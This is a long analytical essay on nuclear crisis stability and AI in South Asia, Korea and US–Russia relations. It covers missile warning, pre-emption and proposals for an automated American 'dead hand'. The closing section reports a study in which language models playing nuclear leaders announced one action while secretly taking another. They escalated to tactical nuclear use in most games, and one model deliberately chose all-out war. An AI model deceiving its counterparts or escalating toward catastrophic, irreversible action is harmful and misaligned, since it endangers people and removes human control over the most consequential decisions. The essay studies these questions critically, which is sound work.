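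In 2005 India and Pakistan agreed to give at least three days' notice before testing ballistic missiles, which helps radar operators recognise a launch as a test. The agreement does not cover cruise missiles, although the BrahMos gives less warning than many ballistic missiles. A 1991 agreement comes closest to limiting surveillance. It bars combat aircraft, including reconnaissance planes, from flying within ten kilometres of the other country's airspace, but it does not apply to satellites, which pass over both countries freely.

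Recent proposals on AI focus on mistakes and speed. Khan suggests that both governments publicly reaffirm human control over nuclear launches, which should be easy because neither has supported giving that decision to machines. Other suggestions are a special channel for drone incidents and a rule that, when an alert is unclear, automated air defences must wait for a second confirmation before attacking new kinds of target. Khan also wants an informal understanding that neither side will launch cyberattacks on systems connected to nuclear command.

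A proposal in South Asian Voices would turn the hotline between the two armies' operations chiefs into a secure voice and data link, staffed around the clock and connected to air force operations rooms. After an incident involving jamming or false signals, each side would hand over its raw radio records within 12 hours. The records could help establish what happened, but they might also reveal how each side's radars work, and 12 hours is a long time given that the May 2025 conflict lasted four days.

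None of these measures would restrict the use of AI to find missiles. The satellites used for this also serve farming, disaster relief and counter-terrorism, and neither side could check what software the other runs on the images. Foreign companies would keep selling images of both countries. India would also be reluctant to accept a limit on its satellites that did not also apply to China.

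## The Korean Peninsula: pre-emptive strike plans and automatic retaliation

South Korea has no nuclear weapons. The nuclear rivalry on the Korean Peninsula is between North Korea and the United States, which has promised to defend the South, with nuclear weapons if necessary. But South Korea plans to use its own conventional weapons to destroy North Korean missiles before launch. It has announced this plan and given it a time limit, whereas analysts have to infer India's interest in counterforce from interviews and equipment. North Korean law allows the country to use nuclear weapons first and provides for automatic retaliation if an attack endangers its command system.

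### Thirty minutes to find and destroy a missile

South Korea announced its pre-emptive strike plan, Kill Chain, in 2013, shortly before North Korea's third nuclear test, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *South Korea’s Revitalized “Three-Axis” System*. It is now one of three plans, alongside a missile defence network and Korea Massive Punishment and Retaliation, which would target the North's leaders after an attack. In 2019 President Moon Jae-in's government renamed Kill Chain "Strategic Target Strike", which War on the Rocks' *Navigating South Korea’s Plan for Preemption* describes as a mostly cosmetic change. Yoon Suk-yeol, who became president in May 2022, gave the plan new emphasis under its old name.

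Kill Chain has four steps: detection, identification, decision and strike. The defence ministry wants to complete all four in less than 30 minutes. Satellites and aircraft first look for signs of a launch, such as a launcher leaving its shelter or a crew fuelling a missile. Analysts then identify the missile and judge whether the crew is preparing a test or an attack. North Korea has fired hundreds of missiles in tests and drills but has never carried out a nuclear attack. Software can therefore learn from past launches what a launch looks like, but not how an attack would differ.

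The Council on Foreign Relations says that a lawful pre-emptive strike would require clear and irrefutable evidence of an imminent attack, which would be hard to obtain in the few minutes available. If leaders approve the strike, South Korea can use ballistic missiles or F-35A stealth fighters.

The 30-minute target made sense against older missiles. Soviet-era designs took up to 40 minutes to fuel and launch, according to the South China Morning Post's *South Korea’s risky ‘Kill Chain’ plans to counter North Korea nuclear threat*. But Lee Il-woo, an analyst quoted in the article, says North Korea can fire its solid-fuelled KN-23 from a mobile launcher in five minutes. The table assumes that South Korea notices the launch preparations as soon as they begin. Its second row shows the most AI could achieve, with the first three steps taking no time and a South Korean missile needing about four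 minutes to fly 200 kilometres.

| | Missile that takes 40 minutes to launch | Missile that takes 5 minutes to launch |
|---|---|---|
| Kill Chain takes the full 30 minutes | Strike lands 10 minutes before launch | Strike lands 25 minutes after launch |
| First three steps take no time | Strike lands 36 minutes before launch | Strike lands 1 minute before launch |

To pre-empt a solid-fuelled missile, South Korea would have to act on earlier signs, such as launchers leaving their tunnels or trucks moving warheads out of storage. These signs may appear hours before a launch, but a frightened government would also move its launchers and warheads to protect them.

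### Reconnaissance satellites, the strategic command and AI

South Korea long depended on American aircraft and satellites to watch the North. It launched the first of five large reconnaissance satellites of its own in December 2023 and the last in November 2025. One carries optical and infrared cameras, and the other four carry radar. The military says the five together can observe North Korea about every two hours.

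If the passes are evenly spaced and each gives only a brief look, a satellite has a one in three chance of passing during a 40-minute preparation and a 4 per cent chance during a five-minute one. A 24-minute gap between passes, which Lieber and Press thought possible if the United States and its allies shared their satellites, would raise the chance for the five-minute preparation to 21 per cent. A pass every five minutes would require about 120 satellites like South Korea's. Drones and aircraft can fill some of the gaps, but North Korea's mountains and tunnels hide much of what they would look for.

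South Korea is working on more satellites and its own rockets to launch them. In June 2026 its defence development agency was preparing the first full flight of a solid-fuelled rocket that could put small radar satellites into orbit at short notice, according to Space Daily's *South Korea's military built a solid-fuel rocket* (2026). The Korea Times' *Korea to launch military satellites aboard homegrown Nuri rocket in 2031* (2026) reports that the national aerospace agency plans to launch military reconnaissance satellites on the larger Nuri rocket in 2031.

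A strategic command opened in October 2024 to bring together the weapons for all three plans. When the defence ministry proposed it in 2022, it said the command would oversee the pre-emptive strike strategy and the forces that would carry it out, according to C4ISRNet's *South Korea to create new command that would control strategic weapons*. Because these forces had belonged to three separate services, a single command might save minutes that software could not.

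South Korea's Ministry of National Defense also wants AI throughout the system, and in *Defense Innovation 4.0* it promises an "intelligent" version of the three plans. The Korea Times (2023) described a related concept, the Kill Web, which would use cyberattacks and electronic warfare to stop a missile before launch and let officers in the field change targets as the situation developed. In 38 North's *North Korea’s Nuclear Doctrine* (2026), a South Korean analyst urged the government to go further by adopting software that recognises mobile launchers automatically and cuts the delay between sensor and weapon to almost nothing. The Pentagon has run its own pilot project to find North Korean launchers.

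Public demonstrations have fallen far short of finding a nuclear missile in a tunnel. *Recon, suicide drones spot targets, strike in Army's future warfare drill* (Bahk, 2026) describes an army exercise in October 2026 in which drones found mock enemy positions, a decision-support system recommended weapons, and a battalion commander then ordered mortar and drone strikes.

South Korean planners have also studied the American war with Iran. *미국-이란 전쟁 분석* ("Analysis of the US-Iran War"), from the Seoul defence research institute KIDA, credits AI with coordinating every step from detection to strike and helping American forces disable more than 1,000 sites in the first 24 hours. KIDA wants South Korea to field a similar system soon. But it also finds that Iran kept fighting, with dispersed commanders and cheap drones, and that killing a country's leaders does not necessarily win the war. North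 Korea could just as easily learn from the war, by dispersing its own commanders as Iran did.

### North Korea's missiles and surveillance

North Korea has made its missiles quicker to fire and harder to find. In 2023 it introduced the Hwasong-18, a solid-fuelled ICBM. *3축체계의 발전 방향* (Cha and Yang, 2023) says this missile strengthened the country's ability to strike first. North Korea has also fired missiles from trucks, from a train and from beneath a reservoir. After Yoon took office, it began to launch several missiles at once from different places, which the Council on Foreign Relations interprets as an attempt to complicate South Korean warning and pre-emption.

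The number of launchers has also grown. *Lousy Deterrence Options on the Korean Peninsula* (Bowers and Hiim, 2024) describes a ceremony North Korea held in August 2024 for 250 nuclear-capable launchers bound for frontline units. Arms Control Wonk, a blog on nuclear policy, calculates that they could carry about 1,000 short-range missiles. 38 North estimates that North Korea has 60 to 100 nuclear weapons in total, so most of these missiles would have to carry conventional warheads. South Korea could not easily tell which missiles were nuclear, and might have to attack them all.

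North Korea's surveillance is much weaker. Its second attempt to launch a spy satellite failed in August 2023 (Kim, 2023, *North Korea says its 2nd attempt to launch a spy satellite*). A third attempt succeeded that November, but another rocket exploded in May 2024. In March 2025, state media showed a large transport plane with a radar dome on its back, apparently the country's first airborne warning aircraft. One plane can't stay in the air all the time.

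These programmes would do little to give Kim Jong Un more time to decide. A satellite in low orbit can photograph an air base for later targeting but is unlikely to be overhead when an attack begins. A ballistic missile from near Seoul could reach Pyongyang in about four minutes. If, for illustration, detection and assessment took a minute each and sending the order took two, Kim would have no time left to decide. A leader in that position has an obvious reason to prepare a retaliation plan in advance.

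### What "automatically and immediately" may mean

Under a North Korean law on nuclear policy adopted on 8 September 2022, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately", following a plan decided in advance, if an enemy attack endangers the command system. The law also permits nuclear use when an attack on the leadership or on important strategic targets is imminent, as CSIS's *North Korea States It Will Never Give Up Nuclear Weapons* explains, so North Korea has its own declared policy of nuclear pre-emption.

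"Automatically" probably means that people would carry out a launch order without being expected to reconsider it, not that a computer would fire the missiles. 38 North's *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* (2022) notes the resemblance to Perimeter, the Soviet system, but adds that the law also creates a command organisation to assist Kim from decision to execution. It predicts a recorded or written order, sent to commanders in advance or transmitted quickly in an emergency, to fire whatever missiles are available at targets already chosen.

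This arrangement suits a ruler who does not trust his generals, because he keeps sole authority while he is alive. But if North Korea stores warheads apart from missiles to prevent unauthorised use, as this model would require according to 38 North, crews could not retaliate at once. Kim would have to order them to attach the warheads and disperse during the crisis, and South Korean analysts watch for these same preparations as signs of an imminent attack.

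The trigger is also vague, since a bomb, a cyberattack or a failed telephone line can all put a command system "in danger". The Kill Web would use jamming and cyber operations to attack the North's ability to launch, and a missile unit that lost contact with Pyongyang might be unable to tell these from the start of an attack on Kim. Depending on its orders, the unit might fire or wait for instructions.

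North Korea revised its constitution in March 2026 and published the text in November. Article 89 gives Kim command of the nuclear forces and lets him delegate authority to use them to the state's nuclear command organisation. The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea’s Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime’s Strategic Posture* (2026) treats the delegation provision as new and as a likely response to Kill Chain, since dispersed missile units might otherwise be useless after Kim's death. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) says the article more likely makes existing wartime plans public. 38 North's reading seems better supported, because the 2022 law had already provided for retaliation if Kim could not give an order. Unlike an order written in advance, however, delegation would let a person decide after Kim's death.

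North Korea's automatic retaliation rule was already more than three years old when some reports in May 2026 presented it as a new policy. The News quotes Andrei Lankov, a historian in Seoul, who called the American and Israeli strikes on Iran's leaders "the wake-up call". Those strikes may explain why North Korea gave the rule more prominence.

### The case for striking first and the case against

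Supporters of Kill Chain argue that North Korea is less likely to attack if it expects to lose its missiles before it can fire them. Yoon said that strengthening the system was vital to ensuring that the North never attacked, according to a Reuters report carried by Malaysiakini. South Korean officers who had worked on deterrence policy also argued, in *South Korea's Conventional Forces Buildup* in War on the Rocks, that their country's conventional forces make the peninsula more stable.

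The other argument is that pre-emption would save lives if deterrence failed. Suppose North Korea is about to fire 50 nuclear missiles at the South, and missile defences can stop 70 per cent of those launched. Without a pre-emptive strike, 15 would get through. If South Korea first destroyed 90 per cent of the 50, an average of 1.5 would get through. For a government certain that the attack is coming, this is a powerful reason to strike. But there would still be a 78 per cent chance that at least one missile got through, assuming each missile's fate is independent of the others'. If South Korea destroyed only a third of the missiles, roughly the share of Iran's launchers that Israel claimed to have destroyed in 2025, about ten would get through.

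*한국형 킬체인 갈 길 보여준 이스라엘* (Yang, 2024) describes a pre-emptive strike that Israel launched against Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, at 4.30 a.m. on 25 August 2024, after detecting preparations for an attack. Hezbollah still fired 320 rockets half an hour later, but they did little damage. The case is good evidence that pre-emption can blunt a conventional attack, but poor evidence for Korea, where a small fraction of that number of nuclear missiles could destroy Seoul.

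Critics are more concerned about a crisis in which neither side has decided to attack. In Ellsberg's model, South Korea's threat to kill the North's leadership after a nuclear attack makes Kim more cautious by raising *a*, the North's loss from striking first. Kill Chain undermines that caution by raising *b*, the loss from being struck first, because Kim could lose his weapons as well as his life if he waits. North Korea's threat of automatic retaliation is meant to raise *a* for Seoul and Washington by convincing them that killing Kim would not prevent a nuclear strike.

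The critics' best physical evidence is a set of South Korean missiles. Arms Control Wonk, summarising an article its contributors published in the journal *Survival*, reports that in 2024 South Korea built nine concrete bunkers at three sites to hold 304 short-range missiles. The bunkers stand above ground, close together and 60 to 90 kilometres from the border. The chance that a single warhead destroys a target is 1 − 0.5^(*r/c*)², where *r* is the explosion's lethal radius and *c* is the radius within which half of such warheads land. The blog's estimates of 420 metres for *r* and 80 metres for *c*, for a 10-kiloton warhead, give a chance of more than 99.99 per cent. Three North Korean warheads could destroy all 304 missiles, so South Korea has a strong incentive to fire them early. Ellsberg made the same objection to unprotected American missiles in Europe.

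Shin Seung-ki, a researcher at KIDA, denied that the missiles are for pre-emption and said South Korea would use them to neutralise the North's forces quickly if deterrence failed. Arms Control Wonk calls this nonsensical. The denial has some merit, because a war could begin with artillery fire on Seoul, and South Korea could respond within minutes with missiles on fixed stands. But one version of the missile can reach Pyongyang from these sites. The South Korean military edited its photographs to remove details that would have shown which version it had installed, so North Korean planners have to assume it is the longer-range one.

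American involvement adds to the danger. Lee (2022) sets out a strategy in which the allies would announce a pre-emptive strike with precision weapons once North Korean nuclear use seemed imminent, while the United States prepared its nuclear weapons. The announcement might persuade Kim to back down, but it would also warn North Korean crews, who need five minutes to fire. To Pyongyang, a South Korean conventional strike would also look like the start of an American nuclear one.

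The evidence that Kill Chain deters North Korea is weak because the United States has always been able to destroy the North, so nobody can separate the effect of Kill Chain from that of American nuclear weapons. The critics' evidence of laws, launchers and bunkers shows what each side has prepared, but no crisis has yet tested whether Kim would fire early. On balance, the critics have the better case about crises, because Kill Chain cannot reliably disarm the North but gives Kim reason to fear that it might.

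### Which side was reacting?

Kill Chain is clearly a reaction to North Korea. It followed years of North Korean missile development and two nuclear tests, and South Korean officials named the North's weapons as the reason. Bowers and Hiim (2021), in *Conventional Counterforce Dilemmas*, see the strategy partly as a hedge against the United States abandoning South Korea. That helps explain why Seoul bought its own satellites and missiles when American ones could already perform many of the same tasks.

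The evidence that Kill Chain prompted North Korea's shift to solid fuel is weaker. North Korea was testing a short-range solid-fuelled missile by the mid-2000s, before South Korea announced Kill Chain, and most nuclear powers have made the same change because such missiles are easier to handle and quicker to fire. Kill Chain probably made the shift more urgent. It is even harder to show that either country's satellites prompted the other's, since each had planned its own for years and their first successful launches came within two weeks of each other.

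The 2022 law is the strongest example of North Korea reacting to the South. In April that year Kim Yo-jong, the leader's sister, threatened nuclear use after the South Korean defence minister spoke of precision strikes on the North's missiles. The law followed five months later, and its clauses on the leadership and command system address the threat South Korea had announced. American forces could also kill Kim, and had practised such strikes with the South, so he might have wanted the automatic retaliation clause even without Kill Chain. The timing still suggests that South Korean statements affected when North Korea published the law and how it worded it.

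Newer exchanges follow the same pattern, though the evidence for them is thinner. *North Korea drops new constitution* (Cole, 2026) reports that South Korea's military described a North Korean missile test on 3 October 2026 as a protest against the South's successful launch of a hypersonic glide vehicle, but this is the South's account of the North's motive. *Seoul launches new drone development agency to counter North Korean advances* (Park, 2026) reports that Seoul opened a new drone agency in November, days after Kim had attended a drone exhibition. Governments take longer than that to create an agency, so the planning must have begun before the exhibition.

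Bowers and Hiim conclude that a disarmament deal between Washington and Pyongyang alone would fail, because North Korea would still face South Korea's growing conventional advantage. The South Korean officers who replied to them reject cuts to the South's conventional forces. President Lee Jae Myung, who took office in 2025, has tried to lower tensions and in August 2026 called for talks on a peace settlement. Kim had said in February that North Korea had "absolutely no business dealing with South Korea".

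## The United States and Russia: missile defence, early warning and automated response

The United States and Russia own most of the world's nuclear weapons. Their leaders would also have the longest warning of an attack, since an intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the two countries. Both keep missiles on submarines that an attacker would struggle to find. If Horowitz is right that a state confident of retaliating has little use for risky automation, these two should be the least tempted by it. American policy mostly fits that prediction, while Russian policy fits it less well. Some Americans also want an automated response, despite the strength of US forces.

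### Warning satellites and radars

Both countries use infrared satellites and ground radars to watch for an attack. Between 2011 and 2022 the United States launched six warning satellites into orbits 36,000 kilometres up. Each can observe about two-fifths of the Earth's surface, so their views overlap. Sensors on satellites in elongated orbits cover the far north, which the six cover poorly.

Russia has much less spare satellite capacity for early warning. Its older warning satellites had failed by early 2015, and it had none working until it launched a replacement that November. It launched five more by the end of 2022, but outside observers believe several have stopped working, based on whether they still correct their orbits. Each satellite can watch the United States for only part of the day. If each had a useful view for six hours (an illustrative figure), four would cover the whole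 day without overlap, and losing one would leave a six-hour gap.

During a gap in satellite coverage, Russia would depend on its radars. On a 10,000-kilometre flight, a warhead rises above a radar's horizon when it is about 3,600 kilometres away, some 11 minutes before it lands. If assessment and orders again take about seven minutes, Russian leaders would have four minutes to decide instead of 23. AI could help them rule out a false radar signal in that time, but it could not replace the missing satellite.

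### AI in American warning and command systems

American early warning is already partly automated, and the Pentagon wants to add more AI. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is likely to be a missile. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for a system that would combine satellite, radar and intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss. Agahi writes that AI could also spot a failing sensor, but warns that detecting a launch is easier than judging whether it is a threat.

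General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told the Senate in March 2025 that the command would use AI to speed up decisions, but that "AI will remain subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans". In 2022 the United States, Britain and France had made a broader promise to keep human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" nuclear decisions. Informing a decision includes providing warning and intelligence, which the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi did not cover. However, the Arms Control Association notes that the 2022 text does not mention AI, and that the same wording appeared in a draft of an American-led declaration on military AI but was removed from the final version.

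Experts disagree about how far the work has gone. In September 2025 Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, wrote in the Association's journal that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3. A year later Kimball wrote in the same journal that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries were racing to do so. Plans may have changed, but Shanahan and Kimball may also define NC3 differently, since software that filters radar tracks could count as part of NC3 or only as an input to it.

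In *The Real Value of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command and Control*, Reiner and Wehsener (2019) used public sources to identify 99 of the 200 or more systems that make up American NC3. They judged about 39 per cent of these to be plausible candidates for deep learning, the technique behind most recent AI. Many of the candidates handle routine but necessary jobs such as signal processing and submarine radio. No designer had told them of a plan to use deep learning in these systems. They also asked how errors would build up across so many systems. If each of 39 systems failed independently once in 1,000 uses (an invented rate), the chance that at least one would fail in a given use is about 4 per cent. Most such failures would be harmless, but the rate is high for a network that must work the first time.

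Shanahan worries more about AI outside the nuclear network. An analyst might use a language model to summarise intelligence for some other purpose, and that summary might later shape an assessment that reaches the president. The president and advisers would not know that a model had written part of it. Shanahan wants analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in work that supports nuclear planning, which would take little effort and could start now.

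### Golden Dome and a weakened retaliation

On 27 January 2025, President Trump ordered a nationwide missile defence, now called Golden Dome. The plan combines sensors with interceptors on land, at sea and in space. The sensors would improve warning even if the interceptors never worked, but the interceptors are what alarm Russia and China.

Most of the system does not exist yet. Congress provided about $25 billion in 2025, and the Pentagon has asked for another $17 billion, according to Senator Jeff Merkley's *CBO Tells Merkley*. Trump first put the total cost at $175 billion, and DefenseScoop (2026) gives the budgeted figure as $185 billion. In May 2026 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which advises Congress, estimated $1.2 trillion over 20 years. AP's *Trump's 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026) reports that the CBO lacked details of the real plan and costed its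 own version, which it called "one illustrative approach".

Over 60 per cent of that money would go on 7,800 interceptors in orbit. Together they could engage only ten missiles at once, according to The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome*. So many are needed because an interceptor in low orbit circles the Earth about every hour and a half, and most would be too far away when an enemy launched. Washington Technology's *Golden Dome plan would cost $1.2 trillion, CBO finds* (2026) puts the cost of this layer at about $730 billion, or $73 billion for each missile it could engage at one time. The general in charge has told lawmakers that outside groups take the cost of old systems and multiply it, but he has also conceded that interceptors in space may be too expensive to build.

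A defence this small could not stop a full Russian attack, as the CBO says. Russia and China object because it might stop the missiles left after an American first strike. Russia has roughly 500 long-range missiles. If the United States destroyed 90 per cent of them, a defence that stopped ten would still let 40 through. If it destroyed 98 per cent, the same defence might stop all ten that remained. In Ellsberg's model, such a defence reduces *a*, the American loss from striking first, but only if the first strike has already destroyed almost all of the missiles. China has more to fear. In the CSIS simulation, at most 22 of its mobile launchers survived an attack set in the 2030s, so stopping ten missiles would remove nearly half of its retaliation.

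Defenders of Golden Dome can argue that it would also make a Russian first strike less attractive by protecting American missiles and command posts. That is true of interceptors placed around silos, but a rival cannot tell in advance whether the United States would use the system before or after firing its own missiles. Russia and China called the plan deeply destabilising in a joint statement in May 2025.

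The missile defence rivalry meets the tests for an arms-race reaction better than anything involving AI. The United States left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002. In 2018 President Putin presented a glider called Avangard, a nuclear-powered torpedo and a nuclear-powered cruise missile, and said they would defeat American defences. O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, traces these weapons to a persistent Russian fear that precise conventional weapons and missile defences could together give the United States a first-strike advantage. Trump's 2025 order listed hypersonic and cruise missiles among the threats that the new defence must meet. Each side named the other's weapons, and the timing is consistent with a reaction, although some of the Russian designs drew on Soviet research from the 1980s.

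### Missiles in Europe and hypersonic weapons

The INF Treaty, which had removed the Pershing II, ended in 2019 after the United States accused Russia of deploying a banned cruise missile. In November 2024 Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile, Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. Oreshnik can carry a nuclear warhead but did not carry one in that strike. Belarus said in December 2025 that it was hosting the missile. From central Belarus, Oreshnik could reach Berlin, about 1,000 kilometres away, in nine or ten minutes.

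In July 2024 the United States and Germany announced plans to station American missiles in Germany from 2026. The missiles included the Tomahawk, a cruise missile that would need more than two hours to reach Moscow, and a hypersonic glider that might need less than 20 minutes. Both are conventional weapons, but Russian officers could not confirm that during the flight. Even a conventional missile could threaten Russia's leadership if it were accurate enough to destroy a command post.

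"Hypersonic" means faster than five times the speed of sound, and ordinary long-range missiles have exceeded that since the 1950s. Hypersonic gliders are new in the path they take, separating from their rockets and turning as they fly through the upper atmosphere. O'Brien notes that Avangard is slower than an ordinary missile over a long distance, so the total flight gives leaders more time. But a glider at an altitude of 50 kilometres stays below a radar's horizon until it is about 800 kilometres away. At 20 times the speed of sound, it would cover that distance in a little over two minutes, whereas the same radar would give 11 minutes' warning of an ordinary warhead.

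Satellites can still detect the launch of a glider, because it rides on the same kind of rocket as a ballistic missile. Gliders therefore reduce warning most for a country with few working early-warning satellites, which at present is Russia, even though it fielded a long-range glider first. American leaders would probably know that a launch had taken place but not where the weapon would land.

### Attacks on Russian radars and bombers

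In May 2024 Ukrainian drones damaged a missile-warning radar at Armavir in south-western Russia. A few days later another drone flew towards a similar radar near Orsk, well over 1,000 kilometres from Ukraine. American officials told reporters they were concerned. Ukraine had a conventional reason to attack, since it believed the radars could help Russia track Ukrainian missiles and aircraft. But the radars were also part of Russia's system for detecting a nuclear attack, and Russia's published policy at the time allowed nuclear use if an attack on critical military sites would disrupt its nuclear retaliation.

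On 1 June 2025 Ukraine launched 117 small drones from trucks that it had smuggled into Russia, and hit bombers at several air bases. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that it hit about 20 and destroyed about ten of those. Russia had been using these bombers to fire conventional cruise missiles at Ukraine, but some of them also carry nuclear weapons.

Both attacks are clear cases of entanglement, and neither led to nuclear use, probably in part because Ukraine has no nuclear weapons and could not follow up with a first strike. The Armavir radar faces south, while American land-based missiles would come over the Arctic, so Russia could still detect them without it. Losing ten bombers also matters little to a country with about 500 long-range missiles. A state with 20 missiles and one radar might have reacted very differently. Russia did widen its stated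 conditions for nuclear use in November 2024 to include a large attack by aircraft, missiles or drones, but the war as a whole explains that at least as well as the radar strikes do.

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired on 5 February 2026 with nothing to replace it. It had limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads. Inspections had stopped in 2020 and Russia suspended its participation in 2023, so both sides had already lost much of the information the treaty provided. The treaty also protected some surveillance as a source of reassurance by barring each side from interfering with the satellites the other used to check compliance. That protection has now lapsed too. Each country can now add warheads to missiles it already has, and must rely more on its own satellites and analysts to find out whether the other has done so. The dialogue on nuclear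 risks that Trump, Putin and Xi promised in November has not yet produced any limits.

### The proposal for an American dead hand

In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who taught nuclear deterrence to Air Force officers, proposed an automated American response to a nuclear attack. Their essay, Air University's *America Needs a Dead Hand*, argues that the time available to respond has shrunk. Soviet bombers would have taken hours to arrive, and missiles cut that to 30 minutes or less. Stealthy cruise missiles and hypersonic weapons may leave the president six minutes at most, which the essay considers too little time to detect an attack, choose a response and send the order.

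Lowther and McGiffin considered three options besides AI. The United States could make more of its forces able to survive an attack, for example by putting land-based missiles on trucks and trains, but it would have to accept the deaths caused by the first strike. It could improve its intelligence and strike first when an attack seemed imminent. Or it could place missiles near its rivals' borders, so that they faced the same pressure and agreed to negotiate, as the Soviet Union did in 1987. Under the AI option, the president would choose responses in advance, and the system would detect an attack, pick the matching response and direct the forces. Unlike the Soviet Perimeter system, it would act on its own assessment of incoming weapons, while the leadership was still alive.

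*America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2024) describes two modes for the software. In manual mode, it would only speed up warning and remind the president of the response chosen earlier. In automatic mode, it would carry out that response, and the president would tell the enemy that this mode was switched on. Several differently designed algorithms would have to agree before any assessment went forward, and a person would step in if they disagreed.

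That safeguard depends on the algorithms making different mistakes. If three of them each wrongly confirm one false signal in 100, and their errors are independent, all three will wrongly confirm the same false signal one time in a million. If a shared weakness fools all three one time in 1,000, they will fail together a thousand times as often. A shared weakness is likely because all three would have learned from simulated attacks.

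In *Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019), Horowitz rejected the premise, saying that a country with a secure second strike "can probably absorb some of these variations in speed". O'Brien made the same point about submarines and suggested cheaper ways to gain time, such as an aircraft for the president that can refuel in the air, or sealed orders on submarines. He doubted that software could cope with the data it would receive in a war. A program that plays the board game Go always has the correct position of every piece, but an enemy would feed false information to American sensors before the war and attack them once fighting began.

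Lowther and McGiffin answer that a second strike means someone has already struck first. This is true, but an automatic launch would not stop the incoming warheads. It might save American silo missiles from being destroyed, and it might deter an enemy who believed that killing the president would prevent retaliation, though that belief is already foolish because American submarines could still retaliate. The proposal therefore improves deterrence slightly but creates a new way to start a war by mistake. The manual mode is easier to defend, since a president who has rehearsed the choices in peacetime would probably decide better in ten minutes than one who has not.

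### Does confidence in retaliation discourage automation?

The American case supports Horowitz. About half of the deployed American warheads are on submarines, and the officials responsible for them have shown no interest in automating the launch decision. But despite its confidence in the submarines, the United States retains the risky option of launching its roughly 400 silo-based missiles on warning, because they, unlike the submarines, are vulnerable to attack.

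Russia has reasons to be less confident that are independent of its interest in automation. It has fewer submarines at sea, weaker satellite coverage and a long record of complaints about American missile defence. It also seems to have kept Perimeter, which fits the proposition too. Air University reports that Viktor Yesin, who commanded Russia's missile forces in the 1990s, has described the system as improved and working. But the Soviet Union built Perimeter when its arsenal was at its largest, and a military may keep an old system just because it already has it. Russia has also said that humans will control nuclear decisions. A comparison of only two countries can't separate the effect of confidence from the effects of habit and of how each country is governed.

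A fall in American confidence would better test Horowitz's argument. Bracken (2026), in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, argues that this kind of tracking is now possible, even against submarines. Horowitz's argument would look much stronger if American admirals believed that AI had exposed their own submarines and officials then became more open to automatic launch, but neither has happened so far.

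### Would an automated threat be believed?

A government might also automate its weapons to frighten an opponent into giving way. A leader who threatens nuclear war may be bluffing, because carrying out the threat would be suicidal, but that would not stop an automated system from launching. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested whether people find threats more convincing when they are backed by automated weapons.

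The scenario is set in 2030, after Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. All participants first read a vague warning from Putin against using missiles or strike aircraft on Russian forces. They then read an explicit threat to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European countries. In some versions Putin kept control of the launch, and in others an AI system would launch automatically if it detected such an attack. The first study, in September 2023, surveyed 800 members of the British public. The second, in February 2024, surveyed about 1,060 people and used softer wording, which no longer stated that a computer would make the final decision. The third, in October 2024, surveyed 117 members of parliament, who read both explicit versions.

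Explicit threats worked better than vague ones. In the first study, the share of people who thought Russian nuclear use likely rose from 35 to 56 per cent, and support for defying the threat fell from 54 to 45 per cent. Automation added to the effect. When a machine was in control rather than Putin, people put the chance of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher and the chance of an accidental launch 13 points higher. The share who strongly opposed defying the threat was 20 per cent with a machine in control and 11 per cent with Putin. The second study's results were similar, but the difference in willingness to defy the threat was no longer statistically significant.

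The politicians were harder to move:

| Average answer from 117 members of parliament | Vague threat | Explicit, Putin in control | Explicit, automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to defying the threat (7-point scale) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Chance of an accidental launch | not asked | 26.3% | 28.2% |

Automation did not significantly change their estimates of the likelihood of nuclear use or an accident, but it made them about nine percentage points less likely to support defying Putin. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the members may have felt less sure of their estimates when a machine was involved, or may have thought backing down would be easier to explain to voters.

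Governments therefore have a modest incentive to automate, at least when facing experienced politicians. Automation would probably be less useful in practice than in the experiment, where the scenario stated that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was switched on. In a real crisis, a government would have to convince its opponent of this, and it is easy to lie about software. Explicit threats also had a drawback, since they made the public more supportive of military spending and less supportive of nuclear disarmament.

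### Language models in simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play 21 games as the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Some scenarios had a deadline, and one was about the fear of a first strike.

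At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent reduced its level of force only a quarter of the time. No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed to the difference.

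In one game of the first-strike scenario, Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war by the fourth turn. In another, Claude wrote that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for a first strike, and chose to de-escalate. The simulation also included random accidents that replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the side responsible was told. Two of the three all-out wars happened this way, when accidents escalated GPT-5.2's choice of an extreme option just short of all-out war.

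These results are weak evidence of what governments would do. Payne calls the scenarios deliberately artificial. The games had winners, and the models were trained on a great deal of Cold War strategy but had no families, cities or careers to lose. A real president also hears from allies and generals, who may object or stall. No people played the same games, so nobody knows whether they would have been more careful. The deadlines of 12 or 20 turns also left more room to bargain than a six-minute missile flight would.

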